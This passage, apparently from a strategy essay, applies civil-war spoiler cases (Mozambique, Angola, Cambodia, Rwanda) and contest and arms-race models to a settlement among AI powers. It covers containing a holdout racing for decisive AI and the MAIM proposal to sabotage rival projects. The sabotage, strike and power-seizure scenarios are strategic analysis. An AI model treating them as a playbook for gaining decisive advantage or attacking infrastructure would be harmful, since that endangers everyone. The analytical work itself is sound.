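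Against a total spoiler, Stedman recommends either defeating it by force or using the departing train. Concessions make it stronger, withdrawal gives it what it wants, and it is likely to call the bluff of anyone who only threatens it. The departing train fits the table because it doesn't depend on finding an offer the spoiler would accept. It aims to strengthen everyone else until the spoiler can do little damage.

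### Mozambique and Angola

Inducement worked in Mozambique, where the government and a rebel movement, RENAMO, signed a peace agreement in October 1992 after a civil war that had killed 800,000 people. RENAMO, which South Africa had trained, was notorious for forcing children to fight and killing civilians indiscriminately. Soon after signing, it began to stall, and it once boycotted the peace process for three months.

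Mediators had noticed that RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, badly wanted recognition as a nationalist who had fought for democracy. Leaders of neighbouring countries met him despite their distaste. Aldo Ajello, the head of the UN mission, had $15 million from Italy to help turn RENAMO into a political party, and he could make the money conditional on RENAMO's compliance. This gave him a lot of leverage, because RENAMO had no diamonds or timber to finance another war.

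The payments also encouraged Dhlakama to keep making demands. In October 1993 Ajello threatened to withdraw the mission, and RENAMO cooperated for a while. But the threat became less believable as the election approached, because the UN had spent $800 million and was very unlikely to leave before the vote. When RENAMO tried to boycott the election in October 1994, Zimbabwe and South Africa warned Dhlakama that they wouldn't accept any obstruction, and the UN and the United States promised to investigate any fraud. RENAMO took part, lost, and took its seats in parliament. Money and recognition had kept it in the process, but outsiders still had to make clear that concessions had a limit.

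Angola's government and its main rebel movement, UNITA, signed a similar agreement in May 1991. It gave the loser of the election nothing, because both sides expected to win and had refused to share power. Both still had armies when Angolans voted in September 1992, and UNITA's was more disciplined. The month before, UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, had told officials in Washington that his generals believed they could take the country in a surprise attack.

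President Eduardo dos Santos got about 49.5% of the vote and Savimbi about 40%, which meant a second round. Savimbi claimed fraud, although the UN's count found none, and his army began seizing territory. American diplomats in Angola thought he wanted total power and recommended an ultimatum backed by a threat of military force. Officials in Washington, where Savimbi had many friends after years of American support, thought he only wanted a better deal and pressed the election's winners to share power with him.

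Savimbi kept fighting, and 300,000 Angolans had died by the time he returned to negotiations in November 1993. By then the government had rearmed and recovered the ground it had lost, the UN had imposed sanctions, and the United States had recognised the government.

Stedman blames this failure on a wrong diagnosis. Washington treated Savimbi as a limited spoiler, but he was at least a greedy one, and he thought he could win. In the table's terms, his odds of winning were good when the Americans made their offer, so he would have demanded far more than they had in mind. Nobody knows whether the ultimatum would have stopped him.

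### Cambodia

The Khmer Rouge was responsible for nearly two million deaths in its three years in power in Cambodia. It signed the Paris peace accords with three other factions in October 1991, largely because the foreign governments backing the factions insisted. When disarmament began in June 1992, it refused to take part. It demanded that the UN remove all ethnic Vietnamese from the country, including civilians, and dismantle the administration of its main rival, the State of Cambodia.

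Yasushi Akashi, who led the UN mission, concluded that meeting the first demand would violate human rights and meeting the second would cause chaos. The mission's deputy force commander, Michel Loridon, wanted a show of force. Akashi thought this would divide the governments supporting the mission and perhaps tempt the State of Cambodia to try for outright victory.

Instead, the mission continued towards an election in May 1993 without the Khmer Rouge, which could still join. Peacekeepers moved to protect the voting, with help from the other factions' soldiers, and the mission set up a radio station to counter Khmer Rouge propaganda. China and Thailand, the movement's old patrons, accepted a non-binding UN resolution on economic sanctions and publicly supported the election. The Khmer Rouge attacked the mission more often that spring but didn't launch a major offensive. It split in 1996,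 and its own soldiers deposed its leader, Pol Pot, the next year.

Stedman thinks the collapse of the Khmer Rouge vindicated the "departing train" strategy, in which a peace process goes ahead whether or not the spoiler joins. The case is encouraging, but the collapse came three years after the UN mission had left Cambodia, and the loss of Chinese aid may have mattered as much as the election did.

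The strategy also made the UN dependent on the parties that had joined the peace process. The State of Cambodia's police attacked and murdered members of the opposition throughout the campaign, and the UN did little about it. When the State of Cambodia's party lost to the royalists, it threatened to break up the country, and the UN accepted a deal that gave it more power than its votes had earned. In July 1997 the party's leader, Hun Sen, drove his royalist partner into exile and took full power. The UN had overlooked a greedy spoiler inside the process because it was concentrating on a total spoiler outside it.

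### Rwanda

In August 1993 President Juvénal Habyarimana of Rwanda signed an agreement with the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mostly Tutsi rebel army. It was meant to end a three-year war that had killed about 10,000 people. The rebels refused to let a party of Hutu extremists, the CDR, join the new government. Nobody had planned for how the CDR might react, although the rebels hoped a strong UN force would control it.

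The UN sent a weak peacekeeping force to Rwanda. In January 1994 its commander, Roméo Dallaire, reported that a defector had described militias training for genocide, lists of moderates to assassinate, and a plan to drive the UN out by killing Belgian peacekeepers. His superiors ignored his request for better equipment and told him to search for weapons only with the local authorities, some of whom the defector had implicated.

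Habyarimana kept delaying the new government. American officials thought he controlled the extremists and that pressuring him would be enough. On 5 April the UN warned that it would leave if the parties didn't carry out the agreement. The next day Habyarimana gave in, and assassins killed him on his way home. The extremists immediately began murdering moderate Hutu politicians and Tutsi civilians. They killed more than 800,000 people in less than three months, while the UN reduced its force and called for a ceasefire.

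In Stedman's view, the threat to withdraw influenced the wrong spoiler. Habyarimana was a limited spoiler who delayed because he feared his own followers but preferred peace when forced to choose. The CDR was a total spoiler that wanted the UN gone, so the threat signaled to it that the outside world wasn't very committed. Stedman thinks only a larger force, ready to protect the moderates and disarm the extremists, might have prevented the genocide.

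### Why custodians misread the spoilers

The warnings in Angola and Rwanda were unusually specific, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain the mistakes. Stedman finds several causes in the organisations themselves. Old alliances distorted judgement, as in Washington's view of Savimbi and France's view of the Rwandan government's troops. UN officials assumed that anyone who signed an agreement meant to keep it, and feared losing their neutrality if they said otherwise. Mediators who had worked for years on an agreement didn't want to believe that one side had rejected it.

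Custodians also avoided reaching conclusions that would have required expensive action. When a peace process became complicated, they reduced the agreement to one goal, such as holding the Cambodian election, and tolerated almost anything that didn't threaten it.

Most of these pressures would also affect members of an AI settlement. A government that had staked its reputation on the agreement would be slow to admit that another member was cheating, especially if the only remedy was a dangerous confrontation.

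Assuming that every party was a total spoiler would also have been a mistake. RENAMO's record made it look like one, and people who had followed it for years doubted that its aims were limited. If the UN had judged RENAMO on that record alone, the UN would probably have ruined a peace that turned out to be possible.

### Character or opportunity

Custodians can use spoiler types only if they can recognise them before the outcome is known. Stedman says he based his classifications on evidence of each party's intentions at the time. Savimbi's case suggests that this is hard to do. Stedman classes him as a greedy spoiler, but also says that he saw the conflict in all-or-nothing terms and cared little about costs and risks, traits that are supposed to mark a total spoiler. If either label could fit Savimbi, his behaviour is a weak test of the theory.

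In a 2007 article, Greenhill and Major argued that Stedman had the relationship backwards and that "the kinds of outcomes that are possible determine the type of spoiler", according to *Identifying Spoiling Behavior and Spoiler Management Strategies*, a student essay published by E-International Relations. In their view, how far a party goes depends mostly on its chance of improving its position alone and the risk it will accept to do so. Any party might turn greedy given the opportunity. Custodians should therefore worry less about a leader's personality and more about who has the power to overturn the agreement.

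The five parties in Stedman's study allow a rough comparison of the two explanations.

| Party | Stedman's type | Ability to overturn the agreement | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| RENAMO | Limited | A few thousand troops in reserve, no independent income | Accepted defeat |
| UNITA | Greedy | Disciplined army, income from diamonds | Went back to war |
| State of Cambodia | Greedy | Control of the police and administration | Forced its way into power |
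| CDR and its allies | Total | Militias and elite troops, facing a weak UN force | Committed genocide |
| Khmer Rouge | Total | Income from gems and timber, but fading foreign support | Refused to take part |

In the first four rows, character and opportunity predict much the same behaviour, so these cases can't show which matters more. The Khmer Rouge fits Stedman's account slightly better, because it refused to compromise even though its prospects were poor. But it would probably have lost an election too. UNITA fits Greenhill and Major's account better. Savimbi's character presumably didn't change between 1992 and 1993, but he returned to the talks once the war was going badly.

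Under the utility model, both sides seem partly right. A greedy spoiler's demands depend on its opportunities, as Greenhill and Major say, but a total spoiler's demands do not. However, a total spoiler with no opportunity may keep quiet and be mistaken for a limited spoiler. Custodians who can't tell the types apart should therefore start by removing the opportunity, which helps against both greedy and total spoilers.

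Newman and Richmond object to the label "spoiler" because a party given that label may have reasonable objections to an unfair agreement and may want to improve it rather than destroy it. Outside mediators can even encourage spoiling, because they have money and recognition to hand out. Cambodia supports part of this criticism, since the Khmer Rouge was right that the UN had failed to control the State of Cambodia. In an AI settlement, the largest powers would be tempted to call any contender that wanted a bigger share a spoiler, though some of these contenders will simply have received a bad offer.

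### When violence makes moderates distrust each other

A spoiler that is too weak to overturn an agreement may still lead the signatories to abandon it. In *Sabotaging the Peace*, Kydd and Walter (2002) argue that extremists use violence strategically, to exploit mistrust between the moderates who are trying to make peace. After an attack by extremists from the other side, a government has to decide whether its negotiating partner couldn't prevent the attack or didn't try. Their model implies that attacks are most likely to ruin a peace process when the partner looks strong, because a strong partner can't plausibly claim that it was unable to prevent them.

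Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance that its partner is trustworthy. An untrustworthy partner would let 80% of planned attacks through. If a strong, trustworthy partner would let through only 10%, a single attack lowers the government's trust from 80% to 33%. If a trustworthy partner is weak and would let through 70% even when trying its best, trust falls only to 78%.

Kydd and Walter apply the model to the talks between Israel and Yasser Arafat's Palestine Liberation Organization. The militant group Hamas carried out attacks in 1993 and 1994, but the talks continued. Most Israelis had expected more violence after the first accord, and few thought Arafat could stop it. In January 1996 he won a Palestinian election with 88% of the vote, which made him look much stronger. Hamas resumed its attacks in February, and Israeli support for the peace process fell sharply. In May the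 Labor government lost power to a more hard-line party.

One sequence of events can't prove the theory, and the 1996 attacks may have been revenge for Israel's assassination of a Palestinian bomb-maker. But revenge could damage trust in the same way. In an AI settlement, if a company in a member country secretly trained a forbidden model, this mechanism could also make other members more suspicious of a government known to control its technology companies closely than of one that plainly couldn't.

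### More parties, and parties left out

The more parties must approve a settlement, the more likely it is to fail. Cunningham (2006), in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, calls these parties "veto players" and argues that having more of them leaves fewer deals that everyone can accept, makes it harder to judge what each would settle for, and gives each a reason to hold out for better terms while alliances shift.

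In a later book, Cunningham examined more than 200 civil wars since the Second World War. A war with four veto players was nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. Wars with more veto players also killed more people, were more likely to involve genocide, and were followed by shorter periods of peace. Because he compared different wars, part of the effect could come from whatever had divided those countries into so many armed groups.

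The finding seems to conflict with the 10,000-unit model, in which a linear contender was easier to satisfy among five contenders than among two because its odds of winning were worse. But a civil-war faction with almost no chance of winning can still keep the war going, so what it takes to satisfy it depends on the harm it can do. An AI contender too far behind to win, but reckless enough to cause a catastrophe, would be able to block a settlement in the same way.

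More contenders also make it more likely that at least one will reject every offer. If each independently has a 5% chance of being a total spoiler, the chance of having at least one rises from about 10% with two contenders to 23% with five.

But a settlement may not need every party to sign. Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, tested the common belief that peace lasts only if every rebel group signs. She used data on the behaviour of the government and each rebel group in internal conflicts since the end of the Cold War. Leaving a group out didn't affect whether the signatories kept the peace with one another, even when the excluded group went on fighting. Nilsson argues that the signatories had already taken the risk from outsiders into account when they made the deal.

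This is compatible with Kydd and Walter's result, although it sounds like the opposite. Violence that everyone expected reveals little about a partner, as with the Hamas attacks in 1993 and 1994. Violence does more harm when the signatories believed that the partner could prevent it. An AI settlement that openly excluded one contender, and included plans for that contender to keep racing, might therefore be more likely to hold than one that falsely listed every contender as a member.

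Nilsson's finding has two limits. Even when the signatories keep the peace with each other, people still die in fighting with the groups left out. Signatories may also mainly leave out groups they judge too weak to threaten them, and that judgement can be wrong, as it was in Rwanda.

### Where the comparison with an AI race breaks down

In most of these cases, there were much stronger powers outside the conflict. The UN and its members could bring in soldiers, money and recognition that no local faction could match. When they failed, as in Rwanda, it was largely because they were unwilling to commit more resources. A settlement between the leading AI powers would have no stronger outside power to act as its custodian. Its members would have to bribe or punish a spoiler themselves, while still worrying about one another.

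The departing train strategy depends on the spoiler falling behind. The Khmer Rouge couldn't win the war by staying out of an election, and it lost support while the other parties gained it. A contender that stays out of an AI settlement may instead catch up or pull ahead, because the members have agreed to slow down and it hasn't. The strategy would work only if the members kept enough of the world's chips, talent and trade to themselves to put an outsider at a disadvantage. That could be hard to enforce. In Cambodia's case, Thai generals went on trading illegally in gems and timber with the Khmer Rouge while their government supported the peace process.

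Withdrawal would probably be even worse in an AI race than it was in Rwanda. The settlement would have no custodian that could leave, so the nearest equivalent is for its members to threaten to abandon it and race. A cautious contender might give in to that threat, but one that wants total control would welcome it.

Peacemakers also had time to correct some of their mistakes. UNITA took large parts of Angola in 1992, but the government rearmed and won them back within about a year. In Mozambique, Ajello had two years to make small payments, see what RENAMO did, and adjust. These corrections came too late for the people who had died, but the political outcome could still be changed. If a spoiler in an AI race gained a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could reverse it.

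Planning ahead would therefore matter more than it did in these wars, where it was often missing. In Angola, the United States and the UN had no plan for what to do if Savimbi lost the election and refused to accept the result. Four months before Mozambique voted, when 300,000 people had already died in Angola, neither the UN nor the American embassy had a plan in case RENAMO lost and rejected the result.

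## How strong a majority must be to contain a lone racer

The members of an AI settlement would have no stronger power to call on, so they would have to contain a holdout with their own resources. Suppose they hold 80% of the world's resources, the holdout has the other 20%, and the members act together. They may not, because each benefits if the others do the work. If they do, they could defend their shares against anything the holdout builds, or they could stop it from building. If defence takes few resources, protecting their shares is easier, but stopping the holdout is harder because it can defend itself well too.

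### What a fourfold advantage buys

The offence-defence balance is the amount of resources needed to attack successfully compared with the amount needed to defend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, credit the political scientist Robert Jervis with writing the foundational article on the subject in 1978. Jervis argued that the easier attack is, the more threatened states feel and the more inclined they are to strike first.

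Economists use a contest formula to convert each side's effort into its chance of winning. In a common version, the holdout's chance is aᵐ/(aᵐ + dᵐ), where a is the holdout's effort, d is the members' effort, and m sets how much an advantage in effort matters. The table shows the holdout's chance when each side puts all its effort into the contest. In the last two columns, each unit of one side's effort counts as three, in line with an old military rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack.

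| Power m | Effort counts equally | Defence counts triple | Attack counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 22% | 46% |
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 43% |
| 2 | 6% | 0.7% | 36% |

If effort counts equally, the majority needs 81% of all resources to keep the holdout's chance of winning down to 5% when m is 2, 95% when m is 1, and 99.7% when m is 0.5. A two-thirds majority is enough only if m is above about 4.

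The holdout's preferences determine whether these odds deter it. Suppose a settlement would leave it with its 20%, or 2,000 of 10,000 units. A holdout with linear utility compares that share with its chance of winning, so it will race if m is below 1 but not if m is above 1. One with squared utility will race even with a 6% chance of winning, because it values that chance as much as a guaranteed 2,400 units or so. One with logarithmic utility would race only if its chance of winning were above about 83%. A holdout that wants only total control will race at any odds.

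The formula compares what each side spends on the race, not what it owns. Suppose the members hold 80% of the wealth and the holdout spends everything it has. If the members spend half of theirs, the holdout's chance of winning at m = 2 is 20%, up from 6% when they spend everything. If they spend only a quarter, the two sides are level. An expansionist may well spend a larger share of its wealth on the race than contented parties do, and if it also reinvests more, the 80% majority may not last.

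### Secrecy, head starts and thresholds

The formula also assumes that both sides start together and see each other's effort. Suppose building a decisive AI system takes 100 units of effort, and the holdout can supply 20 a year and the members 80. The holdout needs five years and the members need 15 months. If the members have stopped racing under their settlement and the holdout starts in secret, the members can still finish first if they notice within three years and nine months. If the holdout can supply 40 units a year and the members 60, the members have only ten months.

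A large majority therefore gains time as well as better odds, but it can lose both if the holdout passes a threshold after which its lead keeps growing on its own. Suppose the holdout's AI makes its research ten times as productive before the members' AI does the same for them. Its 20 units now count as 200 against the members' 80, and at m = 2 its chance of winning rises from 6% to 86%. A high m favors the stronger side, which was the majority and is now the holdout.

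### When both sides spend more

In a race that multiplies everyone's resources, both sides will have far more to spend on attack and defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe examine how this affects the balance between attack and defence if the ratio of spending stays the same. In two simple models, of a ground invasion and of a search for software flaws, growing investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

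In the software model, a system contains a fixed number of hidden flaws. Attacker and defender each search at random, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If there are 100 flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw, an attacker with effort A facing a defender with effort D can expect to find A × (1 − D/100) usable flaws. The next table compares an attacker that matches the defender's effort with a holdout that makes a quarter of that effort.

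| Defender's effort | Usable flaws, equal attacker | Usable flaws, attacker with a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 90 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 96 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The fourfold advantage cuts the number of usable flaws by three-quarters at every level, but the holdout may need only one. The members have to find about 96% of the flaws before the expected number of usable flaws falls below one.

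Armies follow the same pattern. When both are small, an attacker can mass its troops wherever the defender's line is thin. As both grow, the defender eventually covers the whole line, and the attacker can't fit enough extra troops into any one place to break through. In 1940, Germany invaded France by going around the fortifications of the Maginot Line, which France hadn't extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the expense.

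Garfinkel and Dafoe identify the conditions behind this pattern. Full defence at any one point must defeat an attack there, and the defender must eventually have the resources to defend every point fully. Until then, the attacker must be able to exploit the gaps.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors miss and can get in one another's way. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of success and the defender fires four at every missile, one missile in sixteen gets through. About six get through if the attacker fires 100, and about 62 if it fires 1,000, so the attacker gains as both arsenals grow in proportion. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drone swarms might eventually favour the defender, since drones can coordinate and hover around a target, but both writers are far from certain.

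AI is likely to let both attackers and defenders put more effort into finding software flaws. On this model, that would help attackers first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender from the start. Defenders gain in the long run only if they make the effort and find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that if only the attacker invests, the attacker gains. A settlement could be very secure on average and still have a member whose neglected systems let the holdout in.

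### Peace at a minimum level of arms

Cutting back on arms after agreeing to share can be dangerous for the members while anyone is tempted to attack. In the draft paper *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) models two equal states that repeatedly choose whether to build a unit of arms and whether to attack. Arms accumulate, and a defeated state is eliminated.

In the simpler version, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least a certain multiple of the defender's arms. Both states build until neither could reach that multiple by secretly adding one more unit, and then they stop.

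| Superiority needed to win | Units each state builds |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 1 |
| 2 times | 2 |
| 1.5 times | 3 |
| 1.1 times | 11 |
| Any superiority | They never stop |

Stability is therefore easier to reach when technology favours defence or when states have less to gain from conquest. In Fearon's example, which uses the contest formula with m = 1, a conqueror gains 80% of what its rival had, and each state has to build three units before the race stops. If conquest brought only 40% and the other numbers stayed the same, one unit each would be enough.

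Raising m to 2 doubles the requirement from three units to six. The two states would then rather fight immediately, at even odds, than build up that much. In the earlier result, a higher m helped an 80% majority against a weak holdout. Between equals, however, it raises the amount of arms needed to keep the peace, because a small secret addition to one side's arms matters more. The coalition's own members may be roughly equal, so the technology that makes an outsider easy to contain could also make them more afraid of one another.

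Fearon also pairs a greedy state with one that wants only security. In the most likely outcome, the security seeker arms and the greedy state doesn't, because it could no longer win easily. Across five sets of parameter values, the chance of war is between about 0.2% and 1.5%. If both states build a first unit of arms, that chance rises to between 2% and 46%. The security seeker might then survive a war, so it has less to fear from one and may not build a second unit.

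These low figures are encouraging for efforts to contain an expansionist, but they apply to two equally strong states that know each other's aims. A holdout that builds faster is more dangerous. If conquest brings 80% of the rival's resources and m is 1, a greedy state attacks at the start if it builds at least about 25% faster than its greedy rival. At m = 2, an advantage of about 12% is enough.

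The model also challenges the idea, common in repeated games such as RAND's, that each side can deter cheating by threatening to resume the race. If the cheater can eliminate its victim, nobody is left to carry out the threat. Negotiation therefore can't sustain arms levels below the stable minimum. Fearon suggests that arms control may do more good by making secret build-ups easier to detect, which lowers that minimum. For an AI settlement, this is an argument against members giving up so much capability that a holdout could overtake them before they noticed.

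Staying armed uses up some of the abundance that the members settled to enjoy. A later model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) shows that spending on deterrence makes the status quo less valuable to a state, which weakens its reason to keep the peace and can force still more spending. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds, less obviously, that a moderate advantage for offence is worst, because deterrence then takes a lot of arms and wars are large when they happen. A big defensive advantage is best, while a big offensive advantage makes wars likely but they tend to be short and less destructive.

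Abundance makes defence spending easier for cautious members to bear. If a cautious member with 2,000 units spends half on defence, the remaining 1,000 are still worth far more to it than an evenly matched race, which it values at 100 units. A member with linear utility would see the same spending as losing half the value of its settlement.

### Can the weaker side be safe?

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler claims that even very unequal parties can both be secure. This is stronger than saying that a majority can contain a lone racer. If he is right, it hardly matters who holds the majority, and an expansionist could grow without endangering anyone.

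The contest formula gives his claim little support. Suppose an expansionist has 80% of all resources and attacks a contented party with 20%. Even if each unit of defence counts as much as three units of attack, the attacker wins 64% of the time when m = 2. To cut that to 5%, each unit of defence would have to count as much as about 17 units of attack.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's models are more favorable to Drexler's argument, because in them a defender's safety can depend on how much it has covered, regardless of the attacker's resources. A defender that has found all 100 flaws in its software is safe from an attacker with 400 units of effort. In the invasion model, suppose there are ten places to attack and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength at one of them. A defender that fills each place to half its capacity can hold off an army of any size.

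A thousandfold increase in resources might also let even the poorer party defend everything it needs to. But each party would probably have more to defend as it built more data centres, factories and colonies. The software model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, and both models cover a single round, whereas a richer attacker could keep attacking. No amount of equal growth would make the poorer party safe against weapons that behave like missiles.

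Garfinkel and Dafoe note that technology can introduce a new form of conflict, as computers did with cyberattacks. Full protection against every known weapon would be little use against one that a rival's AI had just invented. Drexler's claim is therefore reasonable about what might be possible in a rich and technically mature world, but it doesn't show that anyone would have such defences during the race, when they would need them most and before most of the new wealth had arrived.

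### Threatening to sabotage the project

If the members can't rely on defence, they could try to stop the holdout from building the decisive system. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version of this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

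*AI Safety Newsletter #49*, published by the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, summarises the reasoning. A state that builds superintelligence will either control it and be able to threaten its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals have a motive to disrupt the project in both cases, and the threat of disruption may be enough to prevent it. Their options range from covert interference to open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.

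This kind of containment doesn't require an 80% majority. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same organisation, argue that frontier AI projects are vulnerable because they need huge, hot data centres that are hard to bury, and because security at most laboratories is lax. A much poorer rival might be able to disrupt such a project. But a holdout could use the same weaknesses to sabotage the members' projects.

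The proposal has attracted many critics. The forecaster Peter Wildeford responded to it with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal against him and several others.

Some objections concern timing. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that such schemes depend on outsiders being able to detect a dangerous level of progress and stop it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja propose to treat an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, as one line that nobody may cross. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that inspections could support earlier limits if a recursion proved faster. The second answer is better, because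 a mistaken projection might leave no chance to try again.

Other critics fear that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early, or that vague limits would invite miscalculation. Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger of a premature attack comes from the race itself and would be worse without agreed steps of escalation. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive an attack would have to be.

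These replies are fairly convincing if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but less so if most contenders have already settled, because a mistaken attack on a cautious outsider could start the race the settlement had avoided.

The holdout could also protect its project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM's supporters ask states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, but a determined racer has little reason to agree.

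### Would sabotage deter a linear holdout?

The most important objection, from Abecassis and from Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, is that a racer loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers sabotage. It therefore gives up little by ignoring the threat.

In the 10,000-unit model, this argument applies to a holdout with linear utility but not to one with logarithmic utility. Suppose the holdout's 20% share is worth 2,000 units, and a secret head start gives it a 50% chance of winning if nobody interferes. A holdout with logarithmic utility prefers its share to that gamble, so it needs no deterring. A holdout with linear utility values the gamble at 5,000 units. If sabotage only returned it to its 2,000 units, it would always do better to try. To deter it, the members also have to take away part of what it already holds.

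| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Part of its share the holdout must also lose |
|---|---|
| 50% | No loss is large enough |
| 60% | All of it |
| 75% | Half |
| 90% | 17% |
| 99% | 1.5% |

Sabotage can therefore deter a linear contender, but only if it is reliable or imposes a heavy further loss. Destroying data centres worth billions of dollars would impose such a loss, but quietly spoiling a training run might impose little. Unless the members are very good at covert sabotage, a linear holdout therefore pushes them towards the most dangerous measures.

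The table also assumes that the holdout gets one attempt. If it can try again after each failure, and sabotage has a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, it has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts. The members would have to keep dismantling its capacity, not just interrupt its current project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a rival that races "at all costs". The rival would have to put substantial resources into protection, leaving less for research. In the contest formula, diverting half the rival's effort to protection lowers its chance of winning from 20% to 11% at m = 1 and from 6% to 1.5% at m = 2. The rival's refusal to stop or negotiate would also confirm its intentions and justify stronger measures.

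They add that they don't believe a state facing such a response would really race at all costs. That may be true of most governments, but the reply is weakest against the contender that matters most here, one that values only total control. No penalty can deter such a contender, so the members would have to make sure that sabotage worked. Deterrence would then become a continuing campaign to disable a rival.

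### How much a holdout can do from behind

In practice, a lone racer might not start far behind. In the exchange over MAIM, Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney pointed out that the United States and China were probably only months apart in AI, and doubted that either could gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. If the gap is only months, a holdout that kept going while everyone else paused could take the lead within months, whatever its share of world output.

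The members might best widen the gap by controlling hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the supply chains for the best AI chips as so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. If the members controlled those chains, they could keep a holdout's share of total effort well below its share of general wealth. That would help as long as progress depended on scarce chips, but less so as developers learned to get the same capability from less computing.

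A better-equipped coalition also can't always defend itself against a weaker system. In an example from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very capable AI that predicts how proteins behave might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone had developed with a somewhat weaker model. The problem may be worst where a technology approaches a ceiling on performance, because the leaders then have little or no advantage left and the outcome depends on whether the technology favours attack.

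The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches no general conclusion on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. It warns that tools for finding software vulnerabilities help both, and that work meant to strengthen defence can shift the balance unpredictably. It cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that a single conclusion would be very useful even for cyber conflict, where "offence-defence balance" can refer to how likely attacks are, how much damage they do, or how difficult they are. It recommends steering technology and policy towards defence wherever the balance now lies.

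In areas that favour offence, a holdout with no chance of winning could still endanger the settlement. Suppose the members hold 8,000 units and the holdout has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that would leave them with 1. If the members together behave like one cautious power, they should be willing to give up as much as 2,900 units to remove that risk, which is more than the holdout owns. Raising their majority from 80% to 95% wouldn't remove the threat unless the extra resources funded an effective defence or a reliable way to stop the holdout's project.

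## Whether the majority will hold together

The majority's members would have to pay for defence, or for stopping the holdout's project, out of their own shares. Suppose their 8,000 units belong to four contenders with 2,000 each, and the holdout has the other 2,000. The four can easily afford to contain the holdout together, but each would be glad to leave that to the other three.

### Why a cautious member may pay, or surrender

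Suppose each member owns 2,000 units, and the holdout has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that would leave each member with 1 unit. A member with logarithmic utility values that prospect as much as a guaranteed 437 units, so it would give up as many as 1,563 units, or 78% of what it owns, to remove the danger. A member with linear utility would give up only about 20%. Cautious contenders therefore look like ideal coalition members.

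Logarithmic members look less ideal if containment is dangerous too. Suppose containment carries a 10% chance of a ruinous war that would leave a member with 1 unit. Containment is then worth about 935 certain units to the logarithmic member, which is much better than living with the 20% danger. But that member would do better still by giving up half its holdings for peace and keeping 1,000 units for certain. The linear member would give up no more than about 200 units to avoid the same war.

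Like Ellsberg's blackmailer, a holdout can exploit this even if it would probably lose. The more dangerous it makes containment look, the more it can demand. To avoid a 5% risk of war, the logarithmic member will give up as much as 32% of its holdings. It will give up as much as 53% to avoid a 10% risk, and as much as 78% to avoid a 20% risk.

The holdout must also make a believable promise to stop its threats once the member gives in. Giving up half is better than containment only if the member is at least 99% sure that the holdout won't come back and ruin it anyway. If the holdout asks for a quarter, the member needs to be only about 94% sure. A holdout that nobody trusts will therefore do better with small demands.

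*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers the objection that leaders may be unwilling to use force against a violator. It argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. This inference seems too quick, because the member that would give up 78% of its holdings for safety would also rather surrender half than accept a 10% risk of war.

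### Leaving the work to others

Containment protects every member, including any that didn't pay for it. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) concluded in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that such shared protection leads allies acting in their own interests to spend less on the alliance than would be best for them all, and larger allies to pay more than their proportional share. They supported the theory with data from NATO and the United Nations.

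The lecture notes *Burden Sharing in Alliances* reduce the problem to a game between two countries. The next table adapts that game to two of the four members and shows what one of them ends up with, in sure units. It assumes that containment costs 600 units, carries no risk of war and removes the 20% danger for both.

| Who pays | Logarithmic member | Linear member |
|---|---|---|
| The other member | 2,000 | 2,000 |
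| Both, half each | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| This member alone | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Nobody | 437 | 1,600 |

Two members with linear utility face a prisoner's dilemma, so neither contributes and each ends up with 1,600 units when it could have had 1,700. A member with logarithmic utility would rather contribute all 600 units itself than leave the job undone. A linear partner can therefore safely refuse to contribute, which means both the holdout and the ally can exploit the cautious member's fear.

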